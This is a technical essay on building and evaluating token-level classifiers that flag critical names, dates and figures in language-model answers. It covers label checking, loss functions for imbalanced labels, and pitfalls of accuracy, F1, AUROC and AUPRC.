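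Li and colleagues mark errors more narrowly. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", they label only "11.4%" as wrong. If they can't isolate the error, they label the whole claim as wrong. They label all the tokens of a true claim as right, and tokens outside any claim as neutral.

Merging the "right" and "wrong" labels would not give consistent critical-token labels, because the merged labels would cover all of a true claim but often only one figure in a false one. A classifier trained on them could learn to mark "revenue" when the claim is true and leave it unmarked when the claim is false, confusing whether a token matters with whether the claim is right. Li and colleagues intend this asymmetry for their own use of the labels, which is to reward and penalise a model during training.

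### Checking the labels

Jin and colleagues report no human check of their labels in the main text or the appendices, so there is no direct estimate of how many critical tokens Llama 2 missed or how many ordinary words it marked as critical. Yeh and colleagues corrected the labels in HalluEntity by hand.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, carried out such a check for a related label, the first token at which a failed answer goes wrong, in coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. They gave four language models the answer with a number after every token, and each model returned the number of its chosen token and a short explanation. The numbering avoids having to search for the phrase afterwards. Human annotators then reviewed the cases where at least two models agreed.

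| | Coding | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two models chose the same token | 57.4% | 74.3% | 56.0% |
| At least two models were within three tokens | 86.7% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 7.1% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Humans approved, models agreed exactly | 80.0% | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| Humans approved, models within three tokens | 97.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |

The models usually agreed on roughly where an answer went wrong, but often disagreed on the exact token. A tolerance of three tokens is reasonable when a long solution has only one token to find. It would be too generous for critical tokens, which are often close together. In the Curie reply, "1911" comes about three tokens after "Chemistry", so a labeller could confuse the two and still count as correct.

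The approval rates are probably somewhat too high, because accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than finding the same token independently, and people reviewed only the cases on which models had agreed. In the coding tasks, Tan and colleagues also excluded 43.3 per cent of the failures because they could not identify a first wrong token. The tables of agreement and approval omit the fourth benchmark, GAIA2, which has much longer inputs.

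Human annotators also need practice with the rule. In another part of the study, two people sorted explanations of the models' errors into categories. They agreed on 47.4 per cent of 19 cases at first, and on 88.2 per cent of 34 cases after discussing what the categories meant. The samples are small, but the improvement suggests that an audit of critical tokens should start with a trial round, so that annotators don't have to decide for themselves whether "won" counts.

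Raw agreement is a misleading measure when most labels are negative. Someone who marked nothing at all would agree with 89 per cent of Jin and colleagues' labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each mark 11 per cent of tokens at random, they will agree on 0.11² + 0.89², or about 80 per cent, of tokens. Observed agreement of 93 per cent then gives a kappa of only about 0.64.

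*Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) reports almost exactly this result for a similar task, in which annotators marked the statements in a text that were important enough to appear in a summary. About 90 per cent of the statements were left unmarked. The annotators agreed on 93 per cent of all the statements, but kappa was 0.65. Kappa rose by about 0.06 when the researchers treated different mentions of the same thing as interchangeable. An audit of critical tokens would also have to decide whether annotators disagree when one marks every "Curie" and another marks only the first.

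Disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends can also lower agreement scores. In *MAPLE* (2026), annotators selecting evidence from reports of medical trials reached a kappa of 0.80 for sentences but a token-level F1 of only 0.64 for phrases. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the researchers attribute the remaining disagreement on phrases to subjective boundaries, not to different views of what mattered. It would therefore help to report agreement on critical tokens twice, once for exact tokens and once for whether both annotators marked some part of the same name, date or number.

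An audit must also cover the tokens that the model left unmarked. If all 22 labels in an average answer are right but the model missed a tenth of the critical tokens, then two or three of the 175 unmarked tokens are critical, or about 1.4 per cent. Someone who checked 100 unmarked tokens at random would find only one or two critical ones. A better method is to have people label whole answers without seeing the model's labels, and then compare the two sets.

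A program could also check the labels with hardly any human work, by replacing "1911" with "1903" in the Curie reply and having the model label both versions. The model should label the year critical in both. If the label often changes when a false value replaces a true one, the model is partly labelling errors.

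## Training a classifier when most labels are negative

The next step is to train a classifier to predict these labels in new answers. The two most important choices are the kind of model and the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize. The kind of model determines how much compute the classifier needs and whether it can run while the answer is still unfinished. The usual loss can work badly when only 11 per cent of labels are positive.

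### Three kinds of classifier

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2 13B, to answer Yes or No. It receives a question and the beginning of an answer (the prefix), and its reply indicates whether a token is critical. For the Curie sentence, it would judge "Marie", then "Marie Curie", then "Marie Curie won", and so on. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(label_n | prefix_n)

where prefix_n is the question plus the first n tokens of the answer. A token adds little to the loss if the model gives its correct label a high probability. Every token counts equally, whichever label it has.

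This kind of classifier can use everything a language model has learned about which words state facts, but it requires a lot of computation. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 26 billion for this one. Jin and colleagues estimate that adding the classifier to a generating model of the same size doubles the computation. The classifier can run during generation, but the generating model has to wait for each prediction.

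A smaller model may be enough. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which score every token of a finished answer without writing any text. On one set of mathematics problems, the smallest detector had an F1 of 63.6 on incorrect solutions, compared with 64.6 for the largest. However, the smallest wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 1.3 per cent for the largest.

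A probe costs far less. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find false names, dates and citations. Their simplest probe computes

p = σ(v · h + b)

where h is the token's hidden state, v and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters and adds about 8,000 operations per token. The generating model computes h anyway.

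Obeso and colleagues also trained versions with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. These detected errors better but changed how the model wrote. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9 to 63.4 per cent. When the researchers added a penalty during training for differences from the original model's probabilities, the score recovered to 71.2 per cent and detection was almost as good.

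Training one of these probes took less than two hours on a single GPU. Labeling cost more, about 70 cents per long answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set. Most of that money presumably went to checking facts on the web, which critical-token labels don't require.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network. On long factual answers, at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, this raised the share of errors found only from 68.9 to 70.2 per cent.

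The third option is an encoder, which reads the whole answer in both directions. When it judges "second" in the Curie sentence, it can use "Nobel Prize". *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes one such detector with 395 million parameters. Itkin's own two-way network has only 121,000 parameters, but it relies on 33 features per token, some of them produced by two other models with a combined 1.45 billion parameters.

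| Classifier | Extra operations per token | Earliest verdict on a token |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | about 26 billion | before the program accepts the token |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | about 8,000 | while the model computes the next token |
| Encoder with 395 million parameters | about 0.8 billion | after the answer is finished |

The probe classifies each token one step late because a token has no hidden state until the model reads it, in the step that computes the next token. To replace the token, a program would have to discard that step.

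An encoder can't run during generation because it uses later words, which don't exist yet. Itkin also tested a network that reads only forwards, which was somewhat less accurate. Even that version would need changes before it could run live, because one of its features is the token's relative position in the finished answer, and others score whole sentences.

### The current token or the next one

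Jin and colleagues trained two versions of their classifier. The current-token version takes "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry" as input and classifies "Chemistry" as critical or not. The next-token version takes the same sentence only up to "in" and predicts whether the next token will be critical.

Next-token prediction is harder because the classifier must also predict what the generating model will write. After "Marie Curie was born in", the model might write "Warsaw", which is critical, or "the city of Warsaw", which starts with an ordinary word. If the model writes "Warsaw" first 60 per cent of the time, even the best possible classifier will be wrong here 40 per cent of the time.

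The task is much easier inside a name or number. After "19" in a date, for example, the next token is almost certainly another digit. This fits Jin and colleagues' results, where the next-token version's F1 was about two points lower overall but nine points lower at the first token of a critical span.

A program needs next-token prediction if it has to act before the token exists, for example to decide which of two models should write it. Jin and colleagues avoided this by having the main model draft each token and discarding the draft if the current-token classifier marked it as critical. This wastes about one drafted token in ten, but the gain in classifier accuracy is worth it.

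A probe could be trained either way, since the model also uses the hidden state after "in" to choose the next word. The probe might therefore be better at next-token prediction than a separate classifier, which receives only the text, not the model's next-word probabilities.

### How easy negatives dominate the loss

At the start of training, a classifier might give every token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Lowering every probability to 0.11 halves the average loss to 0.35, but the classifier still can't distinguish "1911" from "the".

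Easy negatives can also dominate later on. Suppose that a batch of 100 tokens contains:

- 80 plainly ordinary words, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.1 of being critical
- 9 ambiguous but ordinary words, such as "won", at 0.4
- 11 critical tokens, at 0.6

The classifier already classifies all of them correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how much each group contributes to the loss under the ordinary formula and under two common remedies.

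| Tokens | No weights | Class weight of 8.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy negatives | 45% | 14% | 5% |
| 9 harder negatives | 25% | 8% | 43% |
| 11 critical tokens | 30% | 78% | 52% |

If the loss is unweighted, the easy negatives contribute more to it than the critical tokens do. Much of the training therefore goes into lowering probabilities from 0.1 to 0.05, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

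With enough data and a flexible enough model, the ordinary loss still produces well-calibrated probabilities. Jin and colleagues used no weights, and their classifier reached an F1 of about 80. A base rate of 11 per cent may not be much of a problem for a large language model trained on 3 million positive labels, but it could matter more for a small classifier or with fewer labels.

### Class weights, thresholds and resampling

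Researchers have mostly tested remedies for this imbalance on hallucination labels, which are often rarer than critical-token labels. The simplest is to multiply the loss on positive tokens by a weight w:

L = −Σ [w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a positive token and 0 for a negative one. The usual choice for w is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, so that both classes have the same total weight. For Jin and colleagues' data, w would be 89/11, or 8.1. In Itkin's main dataset, 5.6 per cent of the tokens are hallucinated, which gives a w of about 17.

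*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio in a detector for answers based on retrieved documents. A baseline that did no better than guessing had an average precision of about 5 per cent on one of the paper's two datasets and 27 per cent on the other. The average precision of random guesses equals the share of positive labels, so the weights were probably close to 19 and 3. The second dataset has so many positives because its labels cover every token in a false sentence.

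Weighting makes the classifier's outputs too high. If a token has a true probability π of being critical, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

q = wπ / (wπ + 1 − π)

With a weight of 8.1, the outputs look like this:

| True probability | Output |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.5 now marks every token with more than an 11 per cent chance of being critical. This is reasonable if missing a critical token is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.89. Reversing the formula gives the actual probability, π = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

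Itkin's results show how many false alarms this can cause. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted classifier found 65.4 per cent of hallucinated tokens, but only 15.8 per cent of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 56 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 230 tokens, of which about 37 would be hallucinated. If the outputs follow the formula, the threshold would need to be about 0.94 for the classifier to flag only tokens that are more likely hallucinated than not.

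In theory, then, weighting only moves the threshold. Training without weights and marking everything above 1/(1 + w) should give the same result, because the formula doesn't change the order of the tokens' scores. Choosing a threshold is also much easier than retraining a model, since it takes only a set of labelled answers kept separate from the training data and the final test.

Weighting may also help the classifier learn. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* multiplies the positive part of the loss by the share of negative tokens and the negative part by the share of positive ones. In an answer with 11 per cent positives, the weights would be 0.89 and 0.11, again a ratio of 8.1. The researchers compared detectors with and without the weights while holding the score on correct solutions at about 96. The weighted detector was better at finding errors on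 all four sets of mathematics problems, so the gain can't have come only from flagging more tokens.

If a program applies the formula to each answer separately, as the notation implies, the negatives in an answer with no positive tokens get a weight of zero, so the detector learns nothing from that answer. This matters less for critical tokens, since nearly every factual answer contains some.

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Keeping all the positives and about one in eight negatives would balance Jin and colleagues' labels. A language model would still have to read the omitted tokens as context, so leaving them out of the loss saves little computation. It saves more for a probe, which can treat each stored hidden state as a separate example. Resampling makes the outputs too high, just as a class weight w equal to one divided by the share of negatives kept would.

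Another option is to resample whole answers. For the trivia part of their data, Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question five times. They kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, and balanced the two groups. But the remaining questions are probably easier to classify than ordinary ones, since they exclude every question the model got right only some of the time.

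Itkin suggests that the density of positive labels matters more than the number of answers. One classifier was trained on 4,250 answers in which 53 per cent of tokens were hallucinated, and another on about 12,800 answers from the dataset in which 5.6 per cent were. When each was tested on the other's dataset, the first did better. But the tests were different, so the second classifier may have had the harder one.

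### Focal loss

Class weights treat all negatives alike, whether they are as easy as "the" or as ambiguous as "won". Focal loss, which researchers originally developed for finding objects in images, reduces the loss on any token that the classifier already gets right:

FL = −(1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t

p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, a token whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 keeps only 1 per cent of its ordinary loss. At 0.6 it keeps 16 per cent, and at 0.2 it keeps 64 per cent. In the batch of 100 tokens above, the easy negatives then contribute almost nothing to the loss, and words like "won" account for a larger share of it.

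Focal loss also distorts the outputs by pulling them towards 0.5. With γ = 2, the output that minimises the loss for a token with an 11 per cent chance of being critical is about 0.31.

A more serious drawback is that focal loss treats a wrong label like a hard example. Suppose the labelling model failed to mark "Chemistry" as critical, and the classifier correctly gives it a probability of 0.9 of being critical. Focal loss keeps 81 per cent of the penalty on this word while removing nearly all the loss on easy words, so the wrong label makes up a larger share of the total loss than it would without focal loss. This could be a problem with labels that nobody has checked by hand.

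Itkin compared focal loss with the class-weighted loss, training each version ten times. AUROC, the chance that a random positive token scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.840 with focal loss and 0.839 with the class-weighted loss. Focal loss raised the share of hallucinated tokens found from 65.4 to 67.0 per cent, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 15.8 to 15.2 per cent. Changing the learning-rate schedule made no real difference either. Itkin concludes that the 33 features limited performance, in which case no loss function would have helped much. A classifier with richer inputs might benefit more.

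### When a span contains ordinary words

All these remedies assume that the labels are right, but a labelled span often includes words that are neither critical nor wrong. Obeso and colleagues designed their loss for this problem, with the example of a false "born in 2002" in which only the last token, "02", may be incorrect. The loss is

L = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

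BCE is the ordinary loss for a single yes-or-no label, i runs over tokens and s over labelled spans. The calculation works as follows:

1. Give every token in a false span the label 1, and every other token the label 0.
2. Compute the loss for each token, and multiply it by 10 if the token is inside any labelled span, true or false.
3. For each span, take only the highest token score and compute its loss against the label of the whole span.
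4. Combine the two sums, raising ω from 0 to 1 during training.

Unlike a class weight, the tenfold weight applies to true names and dates as well as false ones. It stops the many background words from dominating the loss. It also makes missed labels less harmful, because an unlabelled error counts as background, so flagging it adds only a little to the probe's loss. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling model missed about one in five.

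Suppose that a probe gives the four tokens of a false "born in 2002" these scores:

| Token | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| 02 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The token losses add up to 6.03, or 60.3 after the tenfold weighting. About three-quarters of this comes from "born" and "in", so the first sum mostly trains the probe to flag two harmless words. The second sum includes only the loss for the highest score, 0.8, which is 0.22, so it doesn't train the probe to flag "born" or "in".

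If the year is correct, the highest score produces a loss of 1.61, which the probe can reduce only by lowering that score. Once the score for "02" falls below 0.3, "20" has the highest score, and training lowers that one too. A low loss therefore requires only one high score in a false span, but low scores for every token in a true span.

Early in training, the highest score in a span is largely accidental. If "born" happened to score highest, training on the maximum would reinforce that score. The first sum gives the probe a signal at every token until its scores are more meaningful.

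If a program adds up the terms exactly as written, the switch happens late, between ω = 0.9 and ω = 0.99. The loss pushes up the score of "born" more than twice as hard as that of "02" at 0.9, but less than half as hard at 0.99.

Liang and Wang use a softer version, a weighted average in which every token in the span has some influence but higher-scoring tokens count for more. They combine this with focal loss on both single tokens and whole spans, and with a penalty for giving high scores to too many tokens.

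The span maximum would need changes before it could work for critical tokens. Obeso and colleagues' data contains both true and false spans, but every labelled span in critical-token data is positive. Once ω reached 1, the loss would no longer penalise high scores, so a classifier could minimise it by marking every token in the answer. Even if ω stopped at a lower value, a high score for "02" would be enough to minimise the second sum, whatever the score for "20", although both tokens are critical. It would be simpler to remove "born in" from the labels before training.

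### Smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens

Furumai and colleagues deal with a different problem, which is that scores can jump up and down within a single false passage. They smooth the scores after the classifier has produced them, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. (The more common term "label smoothing" refers to softening the labels during training.)

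The method considers every possible sequence of labels for the answer. Each sequence gets a weight, which is the product of two kinds of factor:

- for each token, its score s if the sequence labels it false, or 1 − s if not
- for each pair of neighbours, 0.993 if their labels match, or 0.007 if they differ

A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight that belongs to label sequences in which that token is labelled false. The standard forward–backward algorithm computes this score without listing every sequence. It uses the tokens on both sides of the one being scored, so it can run only once the answer is finished.

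Smoothing raises a token's score from 0.3 to 0.97 when the tokens on either side both score 0.9, and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.03 when they both score 0.1. This fills gaps in a false passage and removes isolated flags, and it improved token-level detection on both of Furumai and colleagues' datasets. It can also join two separate errors and flag the correct words between them.

The value 0.993 is high for false text. It implies runs of about 143 tokens with the same label, but Itkin found that false spans in RAGTruth, the larger of the two datasets, average 9.4 words. Itkin also found that a true word is followed by another true word 99.4 per cent of the time, while a false word is followed by another false word only 90.2 per cent of the time. Separate values for the two labels would match the data better, although Furumai and colleagues found that the results changed little across a range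 of high values.

Critical tokens come in much shorter runs. If the 22 critical tokens in an average answer belong to about ten names, dates and figures, a run lasts about 2.2 tokens, and the token after a critical one is also critical about 55 per cent of the time. With the value set at 0.993, a single critical token such as "Chemistry", surrounded by words with scores near zero, would need a raw score of about 0.99995 to stay above 0.5. Using this method for critical tokens would require estimating new values from the training labels, and smoothing might not help much with runs this short.

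## Testing a critical-token classifier

A classifier can have high accuracy without finding any critical tokens. Accuracy is the share of tokens it classifies correctly in answers it was not trained on, so when only 11 per cent of tokens are critical, a classifier that labels every token non-critical is 89 per cent accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 22 of them critical. A program that never flags anything is right about the other 178, so its accuracy is 89 per cent.

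Now suppose a real classifier flags 80 per cent of the critical tokens and, wrongly, 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. Over ten such answers, the counts would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 220 critical tokens | 176 | 44 |
| 1,780 ordinary tokens | 178 | 1,602 |

The classifier is right about 1,778 of the 2,000 tokens, an accuracy of 88.9 per cent. By this measure it is slightly worse than the program that flags nothing. Other measures are more useful:

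- Recall is the share of critical tokens that the classifier flags, here 176 out of 220, or 80 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary tokens that it flags, here 178 out of 1,780, or 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are critical, here 176 out of 354, or about 50 per cent.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), here 0.61.

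F1 ignores the 1,602 ordinary tokens that the classifier correctly left unflagged, so easy negatives can't inflate it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinations, uses F1 as its main measure partly for this reason. However, a classifier with no skill can still get an F1 above zero. Flagging every token here gives a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 11 per cent and an F1 of 0.20.

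### High accuracy with almost no recall

*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) gives an example of how misleading accuracy can be. Preiß trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to locate errors in ReFact, a set of answers to science questions in which researchers had planted false facts. About 4 per cent of the tokens were positive, so a classifier that labelled every token negative would be about 96 per cent accurate. The labels marked hallucinations, which are harder to find than critical tokens.

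Preiß tested six classifiers with three labelling schemes each, both with and without a conditional random field. This layer learns which labels tend to follow each other and picks the most probable sequence of labels.

| | Accuracy | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sequence layer | 95–96% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With the sequence layer | 95–96% | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In the test answers, 4.4 per cent of tokens were positive, so a program that flagged nothing would be 95.6 per cent accurate. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.08, which is higher than the average F1 of the classifiers without the sequence layer. Several classifiers had an accuracy of 96 per cent and a recall of zero. The classifier with the best F1 had an accuracy of 95 per cent and found 27 per cent of the false tokens.

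Precision alone can also be misleading. Two of the classifiers had 100 per cent precision but recall that rounded to zero, because they flagged almost nothing.

Preiß thinks the main cause of the low F1 scores was the shortage of positive labels, and suggests class weights or resampling. The labels themselves may also have contributed, because some cover harmless phrases at the start of an altered sentence. Preiß trained each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

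### Precision depends on the base rate

As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common positives are, but precision does. The formula is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the base rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The classifier in the worked example has a precision of 50 per cent when 11 per cent of tokens are critical. On a test set with equal numbers of critical and ordinary tokens, its precision would be 89 per cent and its F1 would be 0.84. If only 4 per cent of the tokens were critical, its precision would be 25 per cent and its F1 0.38.

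Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data. Their detector used sudden price movements to detect economic announcements, and they checked its results against official records. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had a real announcement, its precision was 100 per cent. On a set of dates where only 10.5 per cent had one, its precision was 18.3 per cent, compared with the 17.7 per cent the formula predicted.

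The formula requires recall and the false-positive rate to be the same on both sets. The false-positive rate may differ if the sets contain different kinds of ordinary tokens. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags the numbers in numbered lists will have a higher false-positive rate on answers with many lists.

### Checking Jin and colleagues' scores

Jin and colleagues report F1 and accuracy for both versions of their classifier, on all tokens and at the start of critical spans:

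| Version | F1, all | Accuracy, all | F1, span starts | Accuracy, span starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 80.42 | 83.14 | 79.25 | 82.50 |
| Next token | 78.15 | 81.41 | 70.17 | 76.14 |

These scores don't fit a test set in which 11 per cent of the tokens are critical. On such a set, flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 89 per cent, higher than any in the table. F1 and accuracy together also limit what the base rate can be:

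1. Let e be the error rate, the share of all scored tokens that are either false positives or missed critical tokens. For the current-token version, e is 100 − 83.14, or 16.86 per cent.
2. Let TP be the share of scored tokens that are correctly flagged. F1 can then also be written as 2TP / (2TP + e).
3. Solving for TP gives TP = F1 · e / (2(1 − F1)), which is 0.8042 × 0.1686 / (2 × 0.1958), or about 35 per cent.
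4. All of these tokens are critical, so the base rate is at least 35 per cent.
5. The only other critical tokens are the ones the classifier missed, which make up at most 16.86 per cent of the scored tokens. The base rate is therefore at most about 51 per cent.

If the base rate really were 11 per cent, an accuracy of 83.14 per cent would allow an F1 of at most 0.57.

The calculation assumes that both scores come from the same pool of tokens. Scores calculated for each answer and then averaged wouldn't have to satisfy the formula. The paper's appendices cover sampling, system prompts and running costs, but don't specify which tokens were scored.

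One possible explanation is that Jin and colleagues left out most of the ordinary tokens to make the test set more balanced. Another is that the 11 per cent includes negative labels on the question or the instructions, while the test covers only the answer. With 22 critical tokens per answer, a base rate of 35 to 51 per cent would mean the average answer has about 42 to 63 tokens, which is plausible for a factual question. But when the researchers estimate the overhead, they assume the program has to regenerate 10 per cent of generated tokens, which fits a base rate near 11 per cent in the answers themselves.

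If they did leave out ordinary tokens at random, the scores are higher than the classifier would get in normal use. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) shows how to correct precision for the real base rate by reweighting the true and false positives. The table applies this correction to the current-token version for several possible base rates in the test set.

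| Base rate in the test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 11% | F1 at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 99% | 25% | 33% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 87% | 19% | 36% | 0.51 |
| 45% | 77% | 12% | 45% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 69% | 3% | 74% | 0.72 |

A classifier with the published F1 of about 80 could therefore be anywhere from rather poor to good, so the score isn't strong evidence that training without class weights works well when positives are rare.

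The scores for span starts raise a similar problem. If the set contained only true starts, every token in it would be critical, so precision would be 100 per cent and an accuracy of 82.5 per cent would give an F1 of 90.4. The reported F1 is 79.25, so the set must also include ordinary tokens, perhaps the ones just before each span.

The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, as long as both were tested on the same tokens.

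### Scores at every threshold

F1, precision and recall all depend on the threshold. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives each token a score, and its users try three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 76% | 0.60 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 28% | 0.43 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a random critical token scores higher than a random ordinary one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUPRC. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, and adding up the area under the precision-recall curve in steps gives an AUPRC of about 0.57.

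Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but an AUPRC equal to the base rate, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. An AUPRC of 0.57 is therefore good when 11 per cent of tokens are critical, but barely better than chance when half are.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, print the chance level beside each AUPRC. They trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to find false spans, and scored the first token of each span separately from the rest. These are the results for their simplest classifier on text from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

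| Tokens | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in a false span | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| Later in a false span | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |

Without the last column, the AUPRC scores would suggest that later tokens are easier to find. In fact, the classifier did nearly 14 times as well as chance on first tokens, but only 1.7 times as well on later ones. (This ratio isn't a perfect measure either, since even a perfect classifier could do only 3.8 times as well as chance on the later tokens.)

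Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* does so because AUPRC is more sensitive to how well a detector finds rare tokens. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose AUPRC. In their analysis, a classifier corrects one mistake by swapping a positive item with the negative item ranked just above it. This improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top.

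The choice should therefore depend on what the classifier is for. AUPRC suits a program that regenerates only the tokens with the highest scores, because false alarms among those tokens waste the most work. It gives too little weight to mistakes further down the ranking, which matter more when missing a critical token is much worse than a false alarm. Reporting both areas takes little extra work.

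Both areas also favour classifiers that output graded scores. If the classifier in the example output only yes or no, using the middle threshold, its AUROC would be 0.85 instead of 0.91, although its decisions at that threshold would be the same. Jin and colleagues' classifier answers Yes or No, but the probability it assigns to "Yes" could serve as a score.

### Scoring spans and types of token

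Token-level scores give more weight to long names and dates than to short ones, so finding one full date can raise recall more than finding several important single words. A test should therefore score whole spans as well as tokens. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, scores spans by exact match, which requires the predicted span to start and end in the right places, and by overlap match, which requires only one shared token.

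Suppose a classifier flags "Marie Curie", "Nobel Prize" and "1911" in the Curie sentence, where the critical spans are "Marie Curie", "second Nobel Prize", "Chemistry" and "1911". Counting words instead of tokens for simplicity, the scores are:

| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 0.83 |
| Spans, exact match | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.57 |
| Spans, any overlap | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.86 |

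The overlap score doesn't show that "second" is missing, and the exact score counts "Nobel Prize" as a complete failure. A separate score for span starts is useful when a program has to act before the model writes the rest of a name or number.

A test should also report results separately for names, digits, common nouns and other types of token. McDermott and colleagues prove that when positives are rare enough in one group, the correction that raises AUPRC the most will be in the group where they are more common. In one of their simulations, with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent, repeatedly choosing the version with the highest AUPRC reduced the AUROC of the group with fewer positives. For critical tokens, selecting by AUPRC could favour a classifier that is slightly better on digits, most of which are critical, over one that is better on words like "sister" and "not". The report should give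 each type's base rate beside its AUPRC, because the chance level differs between types.

### Capital letters and digits

In the Curie sentence, a rule that flags every word containing a capital letter or a digit would find six of the seven critical words with no false alarms, even though it uses no information about which facts the answer depends on. It would miss only "second", for an F1 of 0.92.

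The rule would make more mistakes in a longer answer, because the first word of every sentence has a capital letter and list items may start with numbers. But if it flagged 18 of the 22 critical tokens and 15 of the ordinary ones in the 200-token example, its F1 would be 0.65, slightly higher than the classifier's 0.61.

A classifier trained on labels that mostly mark names, dates and numbers could learn to do little more than pick out those kinds of words. Jin and colleagues don't report how a tagger or a simple rule scores on their test set, so it is unclear how much their 13-billion-parameter classifier improves on either.

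A simple rule can do almost as well as a leading method in hallucination detection. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that judge whole answers in RAGTruth, a dataset covering three tasks. When Llama 2 7B turned structured data into text, 86 per cent of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half for the other two tasks. A rule that flagged all the data-to-text answers, and only those, had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading method, ReDeEP, reached 0.73 to 0.75.

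The token-based version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on the three tasks together, but 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64 on the tasks separately. Much of its overall score seems to have come from distinguishing the tasks. Similarly, a critical-token classifier could have a high overall AUROC just by giving digits higher scores than lower-case words.

There are several ways to find out whether a classifier does this:

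1. Run a tagger and the capital-letter rule on the same test set. Both give only a yes or a no, so comparing areas under curves would favour the classifier. Instead, set the classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate as the tagger, and compare recall.
2. Calculate AUROC separately for words with digits, other words with capital letters, and the remaining words. The rule gives every word in a group the same score, so its AUROC within each group is exactly 0.5. A classifier that understands more than the rule should do better.
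3. Change how the words look without changing the facts, as in "marie curie won her second nobel prize, in chemistry, in nineteen eleven". The critical words are the same, so the classifier should still flag them. A small fall in recall may only reflect the unusual text, but a large one suggests that the classifier depends on capitals and digits.
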